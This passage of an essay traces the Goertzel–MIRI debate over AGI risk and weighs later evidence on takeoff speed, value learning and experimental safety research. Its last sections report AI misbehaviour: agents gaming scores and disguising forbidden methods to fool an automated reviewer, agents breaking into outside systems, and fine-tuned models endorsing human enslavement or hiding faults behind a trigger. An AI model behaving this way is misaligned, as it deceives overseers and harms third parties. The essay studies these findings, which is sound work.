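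Some LessWrong members would have ignored Goertzel whatever he asked for. After about fifteen minutes on his website, one compared him to a young-earth creationist, partly because he took psychic phenomena seriously. Another objected to judging him by a paper from 1996, arguing that a person can improve a lot in fourteen years. In the 2012 dialogue, Goertzel said he still strongly suspected that precognition and remote viewing existed. This made one reader slightly less confident in hard takeoffs, because Goertzel believed in those too.

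His belief in precognition is a fair reason to trust his intuitions less, including his intuition that an AGI would probably be kind. But it has no bearing on his complaint about the missing document, which anyone could check.

Yudkowsky had admirers among people who built AI. Tallinn told Karnofsky about a talk in Oxford by Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer. Looks had urged AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right!" The remark is second-hand and came without reasons, but it is striking from Looks, who had invented MOSES, the program-writing component of OpenCog.

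### The institute's written reply

After Goertzel's essay came out, Michael Anissimov, a long-time institute staff member, told him he would write a rigorous argument for the Scary Idea. By March 2012 Goertzel had not seen it. He suspected that the institute's people would find huge holes in the argument if they tried to write it out, or that they already sensed the holes and were avoiding the attempt.

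Other people also wanted the institute to publish more. In *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, Luke Muehlhauser argued that the institute would benefit from doing so and gave advice on how. Someone later objected that most readers would find the papers on the institute's website anyway, and that journals restrict what authors can say and make them write awkwardly.

The institute hired Muehlhauser in September 2011, and he began to write the missing explanations. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, he and Salamon claimed that human-level AI had a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI had a good chance of following, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could destroy everything we value". He also co-wrote a paper on machine ethics and outlined open research problems in *So You Want to Save the World*.

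Goertzel agreed with most of the paper on the intelligence explosion but found it unexciting. He said nearly everyone who expected a singularity would accept its three claims, because it presented a catastrophe only as a possibility. Salamon had told Goertzel's students that a catastrophe was almost certain. Muehlhauser answered that the paper was the opening chapter of a book on the subject, and that he had wanted to make the basics clear first.

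Goertzel suggested *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, as a model for the argument he wanted. The paper defended the plausibility of a singularity step by step, and Chalmers had written it after speaking at the institute's 2009 Summit. Muehlhauser wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written such a paper ten years earlier, and he feared that without Chalmers there would still be no such paper.

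In March 2012, in a dialogue with Muehlhauser that had begun in January, Goertzel asked the institute to do one of three things in public: repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was a widely shared intuition without one. Muehlhauser replied that the idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had ever published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He promised to write up arguments for whatever he ended up believing after trying to formalise them, which might be something weaker. Goertzel thanked him for a "genuinely rational response" and said he would stop his own work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity. Neither man changed his mind about whether it would. Three weeks later, a draft appeared on LessWrong under the title *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness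 is the Default: A Scary Idea Summary*.

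## How the two plans fared against later evidence

Neither plan had worked by 2026. The institute had given up hope of finishing the theory in time, and Goertzel was still trying to build an AGI. But other people had built AI systems far more capable than any that existed in 2010. Those systems provide some evidence on three of the disputed questions: whether people would approach AGI gradually, whether a machine could learn human values from examples and interaction, and whether researchers could learn about safety by experimenting on early systems.

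### The institute's course after 2012

The *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published that January by the institute under its later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the years from about 2006 to 2012 as mainly a time of building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning. It did not mention OpenCog. In 2013, the year of the paper on the Löbian obstacle, MIRI turned to what it called Agent Foundations, mathematical research on how an idealised machine should reason and make decisions. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to new research directions that needed more engineering. Nate Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work.

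By 2024 the institute thought it very unlikely that anyone would learn to align a smarter-than-human AI (give it goals that are good for people) in time to prevent human extinction. It had polled most of its researchers the previous autumn, and their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. Yudkowsky and Soares thought people should not attempt the technical problem of alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance human minds first and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted.

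The institute therefore began to campaign for an international halt. In 2008 Yudkowsky had dismissed plans that need everyone's cooperation as unworkable. The institute still considered this plan very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other that it knew of. It had also been pleasantly surprised in 2023 by how seriously the public and politicians took the danger after ChatGPT's release. The institute told its supporters that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. That December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research.

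Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument to the general public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they argue that the major AI companies are trying to build an AI smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. The institute's wording still varied, as it had in 2010. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an outline of its draft treaty, calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" of building superhuman AI with present methods, a weaker claim than the book's title.

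In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) proposed a treaty that would ban research leading toward superintelligence and set up ways to check that countries complied. They wrote that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that the political will did not yet exist. Goertzel and Pitt had predicted this difficulty in 2012.

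The institute's own verdict on its research supports Goertzel's suspicion that theorists working without an AGI to study would not finish first, but it is weaker evidence that the theory is impossible. One reader of the strategy update guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar backgrounds. The reader compared them to the physicists whose shared wrong assumption led them to spend decades looking for the ether, a substance supposed to carry light.

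### Goertzel's reply to the book

Goertzel answered the book in October 2025 with *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, which he said had largely the same upshot as his 2010 essay. He again distinguished a possible catastrophe from a likely one. He wrote that people would create "mind children" rather than random minds, and that these would begin with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

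His main philosophical objection was that Yudkowsky treated intelligence as pure optimisation and ignored the body, experience and relationships that shape real minds. He expected a machine that could improve itself into a superintelligence to become more complex and adaptable, and saw no reason to think it would pursue one narrow goal forever. He was more worried about the period just after the first AGIs, when automation might destroy jobs faster than new ones appeared and lead to terrorism and fascist crackdowns. He also feared that alarm about AGI would push the work underground or leave it to a small elite. He now considered a halt to AGI development "next to impossible".

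Some of the history in the reply is unreliable. Goertzel placed his time as the institute's head of research in the early 2000s, which is several years too early. He also recalled Yudkowsky visiting Webmind in 2000 and trying to persuade the company to stop, or at least to think hard about safety, while showing off Flare, Yudkowsky's programming language for building AGI. Yudkowsky may well have talked about safety, but in 2000 he was publicly trying to reach superhuman AI as fast as possible.

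The two sides are closer on one point than the titles suggest, because Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*). Goertzel does not use those techniques, and he is designing Hyperon partly to make a machine better able to reflect and act morally. A commenter on his reply to their book pointed out that he had accused it of treating beneficial AGI as impossible, when its warning was about present methods. Hyperon might fall outside that warning, though Yudkowsky's older arguments about goals would still apply to it.

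Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, wrote that the people who accused them of endangering the world had no standard argument for them to answer, much as Goertzel had said in 2010. They thought the book came closest to a definitive case but criticised that case as unfalsifiable. Nobody can safely test what a superintelligence would do, but both sides also predicted what would happen before one was built, and people can check some of those predictions.

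The machines available for testing the two plans differ from those either side had in mind. A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, which is a mass of adjustable numbers. Developers tune these numbers until the system predicts text well, then tune them further until it behaves as they want. Nobody writes its goals or beliefs into it. Yudkowsky wanted a machine whose goal people could state and prove things about, and Goertzel wanted one with a readable store of knowledge and some principles programmed in. Results from neural networks can therefore settle the original dispute only if they also hold for machines with a different design and much greater intelligence.

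### Gradual progress

The most direct measurements of how gradually AI has advanced come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March reduced recent figures by up to 20 percent. By May the best models had reached about 16 hours, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring beyond that.

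So far, people have had several years of increasingly capable systems, as Goertzel expected. But gradual progress can still be fast. METR's figure has doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 89 days since 2024. Over two years, the slower rate would multiply it by about 13 and the faster one by about 290. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that a takeoff lasting two years would still support his main argument.

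These measurements also do not show whether AI has begun to drive its own improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and computers stopped growing. In their basic model, better algorithms produce a more capable AI, the AI adds to the research effort, and the extra research produces better algorithms. To find the strength of this loop, they multiply three numbers:

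- The return to research is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Both have recently grown about threefold a year, so they set this number at 1.
- The response of capability to algorithms is about 6.5. When algorithms become roughly 2.7 times as efficient, a model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests.
- The response of research to capability is how much one more point on the index adds to research productivity. They found almost no direct evidence for it.

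The loop sustains an acceleration only if the product is greater than 1, so each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI gave programmers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers more recently said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, and the economists thought even that was probably too high.

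In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, 9 percent against a threshold of 15 gives a ratio of about 0.6, well below the critical value of 1. But the 9 percent is an average, and the economists thought the effect was increasing. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 10 percent in total, the last eight would have had to raise it by more than 17 percent each to reach a fourfold gain, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. The economists did not rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future. They listed as reasons against it shortages of computing power and data, and the possibility that AI researchers would use up the easy improvements.

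*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which AI progress can cross the threshold of becoming self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and can also be fast without crossing it. In the same model, improvements that organisations share can make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single organisation is. Hanson had argued in 2008 that sharing would stop one project from outgrowing all the others. He could be right about that even if the field as a whole became self-amplifying.

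The evidence up to 2026 favours Goertzel's view of how people would approach AGI, but it is little help in predicting a takeoff that starts above human level. Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find depends partly on what the machines can contribute, and nobody can measure a superhuman researcher's contribution before one exists.

### Learning values from examples

One of the institute's defenders said in 2010 that giving a machine even roughly human values was very hard. Language models have made part of this problem look much easier. After training on enormous amounts of human writing, they can usually recognise harm without being given a precise definition of it, and researchers often use one model to judge another's answers. In his reply to the book, Goertzel took the influence of training on the models' behaviour as a hint that machines can learn values.

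A machine that recognises harm may still cause it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an unmentioned security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time in tests. But it also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. It declared that AI should enslave humans, and suggested a contract killer to a user who complained about a husband. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful answers like these 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

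In the researchers' control experiments, neither training on secure code nor training a model to obey harmful requests had this effect. Another control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. That model did not become broadly harmful either, so Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intention behind the examples mattered, not just the code.

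The researchers found the same effect with lists of numbers. They told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences. It often used numbers such as 666 and 911. They then trained GPT-4o on the sequences without that instruction. The trained GPT-4o also gave harmful answers, most often when the questions were formatted like the training data.

In these experiments, GPT-4o itself scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100. The original model could therefore recognise the harm in answers from a slightly retrained copy of itself. This fits both Goertzel's view that machines can learn what people value from examples and Yudkowsky's fear that a small mistake by the builders could produce a machine that acts against those values.

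The finding by Betley and colleagues is harder to reconcile with two of Goertzel's other claims. He wrote on his blog in 2010 that if one human value disappeared, the others would grow something related in its place, but in these models the damage to one kind of behaviour spread to others. He also wrote in 2025 that greater intelligence tends to come with broader compassion, as it does in mammals compared with reptiles. But the more capable models in the study apparently generalised more broadly from bad examples. The weaker models hardly showed the effect, while GPT-4o showed it about 20 percent of the time and the newer GPT-4.1 about 50 percent.

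Models may also draw broader lessons from good examples. Betley and colleagues cited work in which a little further training on harmless examples, even from another narrow field, notably reduced the misbehaviour. In that work, at least 75 percent of the code examples had to be insecure to cause the misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues also warned that answers to their test questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

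On the whole, the evidence supports Goertzel's view that a machine can learn to recognise human values, and the institute's view that it can easily stop acting on them. Hyperon might not share this weakness, but Goertzel's team has not built a Hyperon system capable enough to compare.

None of this evidence shows what goals a superhuman machine would have. Like Yudkowsky's smile-seeking machine, a model that had only learned which answers its trainers approve of might behave well until it was powerful enough to pursue its own goals freely, and no existing model is that powerful.

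### Learning safety by experiment

The experiment with insecure code is also an example of the research Goertzel recommended. The result surprised even specialists, who discovered it by training a model and asking it questions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner went further and gave such experiments to AI agents.

The researchers chose ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and made-up facts. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, and tried them out. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one processor, and the agents could keep working for up to 48 hours. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions.

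A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model resists flattery 60 percent of the time and retraining raises this to 70, the method has achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. The agents had to improve results on three to five tests at once, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved all of them. Another test, which the agents weren't told about, checked whether the model had really changed or had only become better at the tests they were working on.

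The best-scoring method for each of the ten faults also did better than the untrained model on the hidden test. The gains carried over to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. The agents' methods also beat those proposed by 28 experienced safety researchers, but the comparison was uneven, and Chen and colleagues did not treat it as a direct contest. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150.

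Researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, to improve its behaviour. The retraining took about 60 hours and used some 2,400 examples. The retrained model scored 65 percent on an automated check of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. This resembles rwallace's 2009 proposal to use each AI to work out better safeguards for the next.

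Goertzel's method therefore looks more productive than the institute expected in 2010. People have learned to reduce real faults before completing a theory of Friendliness. But he wanted the experiments to lead to a solid theory, and so far they have produced mainly a collection of fixes. Betley and colleagues wrote that their surprise at their own finding showed how far researchers still were from a mature science of alignment.

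The fixes also cover only faults that somebody already knows how to measure. If a new fault appears only in more powerful models, the agents have no test to improve on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argued that much of alignment research has no such tests, and that people and AI agents may miss the same errors in it. People could then wrongly conclude that a machine was safe, even if no AI had tried to deceive them.

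Some of the agents did try to deceive. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a lucky score, but a few disguised a forbidden method so that the automated reviewer would approve it. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The 2.4 percent includes only the cheating they caught, so if the monitor missed half of it, the true rate was nearly 5 percent. Chen and colleagues noted that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

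Experiments can also be dangerous in themselves. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. People survived those failures and could learn from them, which is how Goertzel expected research to proceed. The institute's objection concerned a machine that could hide its aims during the test and resist correction afterwards, and a successful test of a weaker machine cannot rule that out. As a small example, an insecure-code model that Betley and colleagues trained misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

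The agents could try hundreds of methods because each attempt took only half an hour, but some faults may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. Chen and colleagues feared that, in that case, safety research would advance more slowly than the abilities of the models it studied.
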